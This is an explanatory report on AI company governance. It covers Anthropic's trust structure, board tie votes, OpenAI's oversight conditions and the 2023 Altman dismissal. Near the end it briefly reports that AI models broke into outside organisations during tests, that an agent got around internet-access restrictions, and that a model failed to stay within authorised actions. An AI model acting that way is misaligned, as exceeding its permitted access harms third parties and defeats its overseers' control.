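The five trustees jointly vote a single Class T share. If a majority decides how to vote it, as it does when they appoint new trustees, three trustees can choose three directors and four founders can choose another three.

The seventh director would often have the deciding vote and would be the hardest board member to remove. The trustees could not replace her for siding with the founders unless the nominating committee agreed, and the committee could not remove her by itself for siding with the trustees. This gives her some independence from both once she is in office. The founders have more influence over who gets the job, because a candidate they distrust may never reach the board.

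The Trust's directors hold a majority of the seats on Anthropic's board, but the Trust has less control over the board than this suggests. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to go to the effort of removing them, and "may not be able to remove a majority".

### A tied vote on delaying a release

Suppose Anthropic has a new model ready, and its safety researchers ask for three more months of tests. The three directors, whom the Trust chose freely, vote for the delay. Dario Amodei and the other two vote against it, and the seventh seat, which can be filled only with the nominating committee's consent, is empty.

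The charter in force before the listing gave the chief executive an extra vote to break a tie if he was also a director, so Amodei would break the tie and the board would reject the delay by four votes to three. The exception for conflicts of interest probably wouldn't stop him, because owning stock does not by itself count as a conflict here. The shares listed under his name were worth about $20 billion at the offer price.

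It is unclear whether this tie-break survived the listing. loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again just before its shares began trading, and neither The Tech Portal nor La Nación mentions a tie-break for the chief executive when describing the new structure. La Nación describes the seventh director's vote as potentially tie-breaking, but no one can cast that vote while the seat is empty. The final charter, which a listed company must file publicly, would show whether the chief executive still has the tie-break.

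Without a tie-break, the effect of a three-three vote depends on what the directors are voting on. A board normally needs a majority to act, so a tied proposal normally fails.

| Proposal before the board | If Amodei can break ties | If nobody can break ties |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a release that management has planned | The proposal fails, and the release goes ahead | The proposal fails, and the release goes ahead |
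| Approve a release that cannot happen without the board | The proposal passes, and the release goes ahead | The proposal fails, and the model waits |

The tie-break changes the outcome only if the company needs the board's approval before it releases a model. If management can release a model without approval, the directors who want a delay need four votes. If every major release needed board approval, a tie would delay the release, provided that Amodei had no extra vote.

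The trustees cannot order the delay themselves. They can act only through the board, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Their best move would be to fill the empty seat with somebody who favours more tests, but the nominating committee can refuse the candidate, leaving the vote tied. The trustees would be in a stronger position if the seventh director were in office and had voted for the delay, and the empty seat were instead one of the three they control outright. They could then appoint a fourth supporter without the committee's consent, and the delay would pass by four votes to three.

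loops lists the vacancy that Jay Kreps left in May 2026 simply as one of the Trust's four seats. Whichever kind it is, finding a director can take months, while the company may decide on a release within days. A new director appointed in the middle of the dispute would also arrive with everybody knowing how the trustees hoped she would vote.

Even when every seat is full, the trustees can be fairly confident of only three votes for a delay, those of the directors they chose freely, because they could replace any of the three who voted against it. The fourth vote would have to come from a director accepted by the nominating committee or one elected by the founders and other stockholders.

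### How the Trust can change or end

The trustees' votes matter only while the Trust exists and keeps its powers. Under the arrangements of 2023, there were three ways to change those powers significantly, as Morley and colleagues explain:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on the change.
- The trustees and the company's directors could agree on it, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
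- A supermajority of stockholders could make the change without the trustees.

Only a supermajority of stockholders could therefore overrule the trustees, and the size of that majority would grow over time.

An earlier version of the company's charter had a second barrier. Changes to its provisions on the Trust's shares needed approval from at least 75% of the board as well as a set level of stockholder support, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. On the present board of seven, that would mean six directors, including at least two of the three whom the Trust chooses freely.

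By October 2026, the charter gave other stockholders no way to override the Trust, according to loops. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary share required the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock. loops presumed that the power to dissolve the Trust was in the trust agreement rather than the charter.

After the listing, NPR reported that dissolving the Trust takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority of the stockholder vote. If the Class F share counts towards that majority, the founders already have 50.1% and need nobody else. But Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust "with the employees", and Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard legal scholar, described the same alliance. Probably either the employees' Class E shares have a separate vote on the question or the Class F share does not count. In either case,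 the founders would need their employees' support.

Many of those employees own valuable Class A shares and could lose money from a long delay. Class E shares have no financial value, so an employee could presumably sell all her other shares and still vote on the Trust's future. That would remove her direct financial interest in the result, though the company would still pay her salary. Employees who joined Anthropic because of its concern about AI's dangers might also side with the trustees.

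Four founders are enough to choose three directors, but dissolving the Trust requires all seven, so any one of them can protect it. However, the seven are unusually close, and a founder who sided with the trustees would have to hold out against six old colleagues. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that they have stayed together for more than five years since leaving OpenAI and that some of them met more than a decade ago.

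The trust agreement may still be secret. In October, loops thought Anthropic might publish it during the listing process, because companies file many important agreements with the prospectus. Press accounts of the listing describe the Trust from the prospectus but do not quote the agreement, so they do not show that Anthropic has published it. Without the agreement's text, outsiders cannot check the exact majority needed to end the Trust, or whether a smaller majority could remove some of its powers.

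A Voting Agreement could matter as much. The charter of October 2026 implied that the Trust had signed one, which was also secret at the time. loops warned that it might oblige the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. There is no evidence that it does, but such an obligation could limit the trustees' freedom without anyone changing or ending the Trust.

### Why the designers wanted an override

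Anthropic and Morley and colleagues wanted a way to correct the Trust if it went wrong, because nobody had tried one like it before. They set the required majority to rise over time because Anthropic would gain experience with the Trust, and because a firm commitment would matter more as the company's technology became more powerful.

The trustees could make a serious mistake. For example, a majority might come to believe, on poor evidence, that a competitor was about to build a dangerous model, and replace their directors with people who wanted to rush to release Anthropic's own model first. When the Trust had only three members, two trustees could have done this, at least with the seats the trustees control outright. Stockholders cannot vote trustees out, so without an override they could only hope the trustees changed their minds. Unilever was in that position with the Ben & Jerry's directors,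 who "couldn't easily be removed", as Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026).

The founders and employees who can end the Trust can use that override even when the trustees are right. A justified delay might cost the company as much money as a foolish one, and the founders and employees would lose by either. The founders' pledge to give away most of their wealth weakens their financial motive, but it doesn't change their pride in the company or their belief that the world is safer if Anthropic stays ahead.

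Anthropic could make the override harder to misuse by requiring the founders to publish their reasons and wait several months before the Trust ended. The delay would give the public, the employees and the government time to respond, and a founder who had agreed in anger might reconsider. But if the trustees were doing harm, the delay would also give them several more months to do it. A shorter wait, with a court able to suspend the trustees' votes in an emergency, might be a reasonable compromise.

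### What happens when the founders leave

As founders leave Founder LLC, those who stay gain power, because the Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the general vote and each remaining member still has one vote on how to use it. Controlling the share takes four votes when there are seven members, three when there are five, and two when there are three.

If the number of founders in Founder LLC stays below three for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins. Anthropic then cancels the Class F and Class E shares and pays nothing for them, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The whole process takes about eighteen months.

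Class A stockholders would then elect the directors outside Class T without the founders' special vote. According to KSL, Anthropic's board would also be split into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Companies have often used staggered terms like these to resist hostile takeovers. If each group contained one of the three stockholder-elected directors, someone who bought most of the Class A shares could replace only one a year, and would have only three of the seven seats after three years.

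The new terms could also make the Trust slower to act. In Delaware, stockholders can normally remove a director from a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. A director's vote against a delay would hardly count as cause. Unless Anthropic's charter lets the Trust remove its directors without cause, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace one who had disappointed them.

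It is less clear who could end the Trust once the founders are gone. A rule that requires the consent of all seven founders cannot be applied literally after one of them dies, and employees lose their Class E votes when the founders lose the Class F share. If nobody takes over the power to end the Trust, the trustees will choose their own successors and most or all of the Class T directors, and no one will be able to overrule them, which Fried and Reiter would find alarming. If ordinary stockholders take it over, the trustees will depend on the investors whose influence they are supposed to limit.

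Anthropic has at least considered what would happen if someone not bound by its mission came to hold the Class T share. KSL reported that the company's rules would still require directors to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. Those provisions would help only if someone could enforce them.

### Who can enforce the mission in court

A member of the public cannot sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting its mission, even if the company's models might affect her. Under Delaware law, only stockholders who own enough shares can sue to make the directors balance the company's three interests.

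Stockholders of an unlisted public benefit corporation must together own at least 2% of its shares to sue under section 367 of the Delaware Code. If the company is listed, they need the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth of shares. Anthropic's listing has therefore made such a lawsuit far easier to start. At the offer price, 2% of the company was worth about $22 billion, while $2 million bought about 24,000 shares.

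Some Anthropic employees own enough shares to meet that test. A charity or campaign group could also buy enough shares, but it could normally sue on the company's behalf only over decisions made after it bought them.

Winning such a lawsuit would be much harder than filing it. The directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and do not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that read the safety tests, discussed them and then released the model early would probably meet that standard. A stockholder who sued because they thought the board was too cautious would face the same obstacle. Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, The Straits Times reported.

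The Trust probably could not bring this kind of lawsuit. It owns a single share with no claim on profits, which is far less than 2% of the company and has no obvious market value. If the directors neglected the mission, the trustees would have to replace them or ask a larger stockholder to sue.

The company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders can enforce the trustees' legal duties. Anthropic has not said how large a stake such a group needs. If the minimum were only 1%, a group would have needed about $11 billion in shares at the offer price. Some founders and large investors could hold that much, but a group of worried employees would find it difficult.

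*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* pointed out that the people who can sue the trustees are unlikely to do so over a reckless but profitable release. A few large stockholders might, perhaps because they own other businesses that an AI disaster would damage. Anthropic could also give the right to sue to an independent organisation without shares, but would then need a way to stop that organisation from suing over every disagreement.

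State attorneys general often enforce the obligations of trusts and nonprofits that serve the public, but Anthropic's Trust relies on a Delaware law for trusts whose purposes are not charitable. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that has abused its powers, but that remedy would be far too drastic for a dispute over a few months of tests.

### The attorneys general's conditions at OpenAI

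OpenAI's parent is a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, have authority over how it uses its assets. Both reviewed the restructuring of October 2025 and let it go ahead on conditions. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out the main ones:

- The OpenAI Foundation keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
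- The company has the same mission as the Foundation.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only that mission.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation. It can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but may attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
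- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including that chair, must be people who do not sit on the company's board.
- The Foundation has access to the company's research, AI models and employees.
- The attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

In a tied vote like the one above, these conditions would give OpenAI's overseers two advantages over Anthropic's trustees. The Safety and Security Committee could stop the release without needing a fourth vote on the company's board. OpenAI's directors would also have to ignore stockholders' returns when they voted, whereas Anthropic's directors must weigh their own stockholders' returns against the mission.

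OpenAI's overseers are also harder to abolish. Its stockholders cannot vote to dissolve the Foundation, and the company would have to notify the attorney general, an elected official, before significantly changing how the Foundation controls it. If she thought the change would go against the Foundation's charitable purpose, she could go to court without being a stockholder. Anthropic's founders need each other's support and that of enough stockholders to end the Trust, but no attorney general has reserved a similar right to advance notice.

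The Foundation's stronger legal position helps only if its directors use it. Nine of the eleven also sit on the company's board, so OpenAI's executives have less need to override them. Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the company but easier to overrule. An oversight body with the Foundation's legal protections and the Anthropic trustees' separation from the company would be stronger than either, but its mistakes would be very hard to correct.

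Oversight by the attorneys general also has limits. Advance notice does not give them a veto, and a lawsuit could take far longer than a decision to release a model. They are elected, so their successors may care less about AI. They may also want things from the company that have little to do with its mission. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced the agreement, he listed OpenAI's promise to stay in California among the concessions he had won. Strict enforcement could give the company a reason to want to leave.

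## What oversight bodies have done when it was costly

In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the company's chief executive, then agreed four days later to take him back. This remains the best-documented attempt by an AI company's overseers to force a costly decision on it. Anthropic's Trust has appointed directors, sometimes more than a year after gaining the right to, but nobody outside the company has shown that the Trust ever made Anthropic give something up. In 2026 both companies paused some of their work and OpenAI shelved a model, though it is unclear how much their overseers influenced these decisions.

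### How to tell whether an overseer made a difference

An oversight body constrains a company when it makes the company do something it would not otherwise have done. Trustees who asked for a delay that executives had already planned would not meet that standard. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test of Anthropic's structure to come when serving the public is expensive, according to Infobae's *Los siete fundadores de Anthropic tendrán la mitad de los votos* (2026). She asked whether the company would revise its safety limits under competition from Chinese open-source models that answer almost any request.

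Outsiders rarely know what a company would otherwise have done, and much of an overseer's influence leaves no trace. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the Trust before it takes certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. A trustee who received such a notice could call the chief executive and say that she would replace any director who voted for the plan. The company might then drop the plan without the public learning of it, since companies seldom announce the plans they abandon.

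A trustee may not even need to object, because executives who expect an objection may never make the proposal. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this effect the rule of anticipated reactions. An empty public record after ten years could therefore mean either that the trust had worked well or that the executives had always ignored it.

Outsiders can also give overseers too much credit. A company may hold back a model because it fears lawsuits, and its oversight body may have learned of the decision only when the company announced it publicly.

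How much silence should count against an overseer depends on how likely an objection was to become public. Let *p* be the probability, before any news, that the trustees objected to a decision, and *v* the chance that outsiders would have heard about an objection. If outsiders hear nothing, the probability that the trustees objected falls to

*p*(1 − *v*) / (*p*(1 − *v*) + 1 − *p*)

As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that an oversight body has objected to a company's decision. If only one in five objections becomes public, silence lowers that chance to 44%. If nine in ten become public, silence lowers it to 9%. Anthropic's trustees do most of their work in private, so their situation is probably closer to the first case. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis expects the stock market listing to make Anthropic disclose more, because investors and regulators will ask questions,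 Infobae reported. Silence would then be stronger evidence that the trustees had not objected.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fully controlled its for-profit subsidiary. A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive, and investors had no vote. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. In its agreement with investors, OpenAI advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

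Six people sat on the board that November. Three worked for the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo of Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked at the Georgetown research centre that Jason Matheny had founded. Three other directors had left earlier in the year, including the investor Reid Hoffman, who wanted to avoid conflicts with his investments in other AI companies. The board had not replaced them, so four votes were enough to remove Altman.

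Each side had reason to suspect the other of a conflict of interest. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI without telling the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and that Altman had no personal investment in the fund. Toner also said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

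Altman had a complaint about Toner too, over a paper she co-wrote and published in October 2023. It compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude. He thought the paper harmed OpenAI while a US regulator was investigating the company. According to Toner, he then misled other directors to try to push her off the board. Altman's supporters pointed to Toner's and McCauley's links to effective altruism, and to D'Angelo's chatbot business. None of these three directors held equity in OpenAI. Sutskever had a financial interest in the company and still voted to dismiss Altman.

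The directors lost control of events over one weekend:

- *Friday 17 November.* Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Their statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and gave no examples. Microsoft heard only minutes before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned that evening.
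- *Saturday 18 November.* Investors and executives pressed the board to bring Altman back. The chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal was not a response to wrongdoing or to the company's safety practices.
- *Sunday 19 November.* Talks failed, and the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. That night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there.
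- *Monday 20 November.* Employees demanded in a letter that the directors resign, and threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. By evening nearly all of them had signed. Sutskever signed too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.
- *Tuesday 21 November.* The directors agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers joined him.

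The Information reported that during the crisis the directors also asked Dario Amodei whether he would replace Altman and merge Anthropic with OpenAI, and that he declined. This gave OpenAI's staff another reason to wonder whose interests the board served, particularly after Toner's paper.

The departing directors won two concessions. Altman did not immediately get his board seat back, and the new board had to commission an independent investigation. The law firm WilmerHale conducted it, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024, and Altman rejoined the board.

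According to the summary, the directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry, advance notice to important stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond.

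Other accounts give safety a larger role in Altman's dismissal. Fortune described it as reportedly driven in part by safety concerns. Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that Altman's conduct had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. The accounts may differ less than they seem to. If directors cannot trust what a chief executive tells them about safety reviews, that distrust matters largely because of safety. The full report of the review might resolve this, but OpenAI did not publish it. Taylor and Summers, who supervised the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back.

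### Legal power and practical power

The directors' legal power to dismiss Altman was effective. He lost his job the same day, two interim chief executives followed him, and no court or investor overturned the vote. He could return only because the directors who had dismissed him agreed to it.

The board's practical power was much weaker because OpenAI's work could move to Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computers and was now offering its researchers jobs. If all the researchers had accepted, the nonprofit would have controlled an almost empty company.

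The employees' letter claimed that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That position can make sense for a charity meant to benefit humanity, which should be willing to close a business that does more harm than good. But the staff would have carried on much the same work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit above them. Destroying OpenAI would not have stopped the work that worried the directors, so their strongest threat was of little use to the mission.

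OpenAI's directors also handled Altman's firing badly. They told staff almost nothing about their reasons, while Altman's allies spoke freely. They had not prepared Microsoft or found a permanent successor. If they had presented their evidence on the first day, they might have kept more of the staff on their side, although many employees also stood to lose money if the company collapsed.

The episode is weaker evidence about whether overseers can enforce smaller demands. Dismissing a popular founder is about the most drastic step a board can take. Employees are unlikely to leave together because a committee has asked for another month of tests, and Microsoft would have had less reason to offer them jobs. Overseers who cannot remove a chief executive may therefore still be able to impose a delay of that kind.

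### How quickly the Trust has filled its seats

Anthropic's Trust has often been slow to appoint directors, though doing so is a much less drastic use of power than removing a chief executive. TIME reported in May 2024 that the Trust could elect one of the company's five directors, rising to two in July and three in November. The table compares those dates and the board's later expansion with the appointments.

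| Directors the Trust could elect | From | When it had chosen that many | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | May 2024 or earlier | May 2024, with Jay Kreps | Unclear |
| 2 of 5 | July 2024 | May 2025, with Reed Hastings | About 10 months |
| 3 of 5 | November 2024 | February 2026 if Chris Liddell was its choice; otherwise April 2026, with Vas Narasimhan | About 15 or 17 months |
| 4 of 7 | February 2026 | April 2026 if Liddell was its choice; otherwise not by October 2026 | About 2 months, or at least 8 |

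The board still had four members after Kreps's appointment because Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy left at the same time. Anthropic said he left to concentrate on his work there.

Anthropic has explained the Trust's choice of directors more than the timing of their appointments. Advanced Television reported that when Hastings joined, the company said the Trust was continuing to build a board with diverse expertise. In 2023, Anthropic had tied the growth of the Trust's powers to dates and fundraising milestones. The Trust was ahead of schedule on the promised majority by 2027 and was late only in using the rights it already had.

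The majority was also short-lived. According to Financial Express, the Trust's directors gained it when Narasimhan joined. Kreps resigned 38 days later, and his seat was still empty in October.

Outsiders found it hard to keep track. That same month, Kahn wrote that the Trust could elect a growing share of the board and "eventually a majority", as if this were still to come.

The delays may have innocent explanations. Suitable directors are hard to find, and many have ties to competitors or customers. The Trust had only three members for much of 2026. The trustees may also have been content with the board's decisions and seen no need to hurry, in which case a faster appointment would have changed little.

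But the executives were on the board throughout, and an empty Trust seat always improved their position. Trustees who leave an easy power unused for more than a year also give outsiders less reason to expect them to use a hard one. They might enter a serious dispute without all the directors they are entitled to, though the delay isn't evidence that they would give in.

According to Infobae, the safeguards on one of the Trust's four seats now include an employee vote if the company and the Trust disagree. This could make a future dispute easier for the public to see, because a vote among thousands of employees would be hard to keep secret.

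### Anthropic's dropped pledge and its pauses in 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic, then worth about $4 billion, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models get ahead of the safeguards, as quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. One longtime critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could listen to the sirens without steering towards them.

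Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Earlier versions of the policy required the board to consult the Trust before approving a revision, and entitled the trustees to reports on how the company was carrying out the policy. Unless Anthropic broke its own rules, the trustees therefore knew about the change in advance. It is unclear whether they agreed, won changes to the text, or objected unsuccessfully.

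The trustees may sincerely share the executives' outlook, so agreeing with them would not prove capture. But Anthropic (2023) said it created the Trust to make directors accountable at "key junctures", when a decision would have consequences far beyond the company. Dropping the pause pledge looks like one of those junctures. A short public opinion from the trustees, even a favourable one, would have shown that they had examined the arguments.

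The three trustees were not in a strong position to resist the revision. Only Neil Buddy Shah was a trustee when Anthropic made the original pledge, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined about five weeks before the revision took effect.

The revision also makes the trustees' work harder. Before it, trustees who wanted a pause could cite the company's pledge. Now they have to persuade directors that a pause is wise, and executives can reply that the policy no longer calls for one when competitors are close.

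Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it whatever others did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He thinks the filing understates the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic does warn investors in the filing that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit purpose, as NDTV Profit noted. Such a warning helps protect a company from lawsuits even if the company never gives anything up. Infobae recalled that Google put its motto "Don't be evil" in its own prospectus in 2004. The motto was not binding, and critics say that Google abandoned it.

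Anthropic did make some sacrifices in the summer of 2026. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

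These pauses meet only part of the test, because the executives had their own good reasons to stop. Their models had attacked outsiders, and another incident could have brought lawsuits or new regulation. Crediting the Trust would require evidence that the trustees asked for a pause, or for a longer one, before the executives had decided.

The trustees may not have been involved. The two examples of advance notice in loops would not cover a failed test or a pause in training, and the board's safety and risk committee would be an obvious place to discuss such an incident. On 9 July, three weeks before the disclosure, Anthropic had described the Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". If the trustees influenced the response, the company could have said so without revealing anything confidential.

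Five days after the disclosure, Cuéllar left the Trust for his job at Anthropic, so the Trust was short of members while the company dealt with the incidents.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI gave up more than Anthropic did that summer. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models it was preparing to release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. At the end of that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI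 had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

The Safety and Security Committee, which can hold back a release, was overseeing the Hugging Face investigation, so it had at least one official role in the company's response. But it is unclear whether the committee demanded the pauses in August and September, supported proposals from management, or heard about each pause afterwards. Its role in the decision to shelve the model is also unclear.

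Management could have made all of these decisions by itself. OpenAI was considering a stock market listing, and releasing a model that exceeded its instructions could have harmed the company far more than a delay. Its agents had also just attacked another company, so management didn't need the nonprofit to point out that there was a problem.

Zico Kolter's testimony that the committee twice formally asked for a delay is better evidence of oversight than any of the pauses, because it concerns what the overseers did. If OpenAI had planned to release on time and waited because the committee asked, the committee constrained the company. The length of each delay also matters. A week's wait for missing test results would be useful but a small sacrifice for OpenAI, whereas a wait of several months would show that the committee could make the company give up a good deal.

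Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September, too late to have influenced the August pauses as a director. He could have had a say in the later decisions. GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved the same month he joined, but the timing may be a coincidence.

### What outside scores measure

Several groups of researchers rate AI companies on safety and governance, mostly using documents the companies publish. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies by checking each one's written safety policy against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

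The median score for risk governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%. A company that matched the highest score on each governance criterion would have scored 75%, so companies could have scored much higher by adopting practices their competitors already used. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

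These scores measure what companies have promised. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not reflect what companies do, that scoring involves judgement, and that they assessed only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company can be carefully managed despite a vague policy, or ignore an excellent one.

The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, is broader, with 33 indicators in six areas. A panel of experts grades the companies on public information and their answers to a questionnaire. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI a C. The questionnaire can reveal policies that a company has not published, but the panel cannot observe a board's debate over a release.

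OpenAI's board would have scored well in a governance assessment in October 2023. An assessor would have found a nonprofit in full control, outside directors without shares, and a simple procedure for dismissing the chief executive. Few scoring systems would have included how many employees would leave if the directors dismissed him, which was the question that mattered a month later.

Scores also go out of date. Stelling and colleagues published theirs in 2025, before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. They had already found that some companies weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell this from a sensible revision unless the company published its changes and the reasons for them.

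Outsiders may learn more from low scores than from high ones. If a policy does not name anyone who can stop a release, an overseer who wants to stop one will first have to argue that she is allowed to. With a clear rule she would not need to, though executives and staff could still resist her decision.
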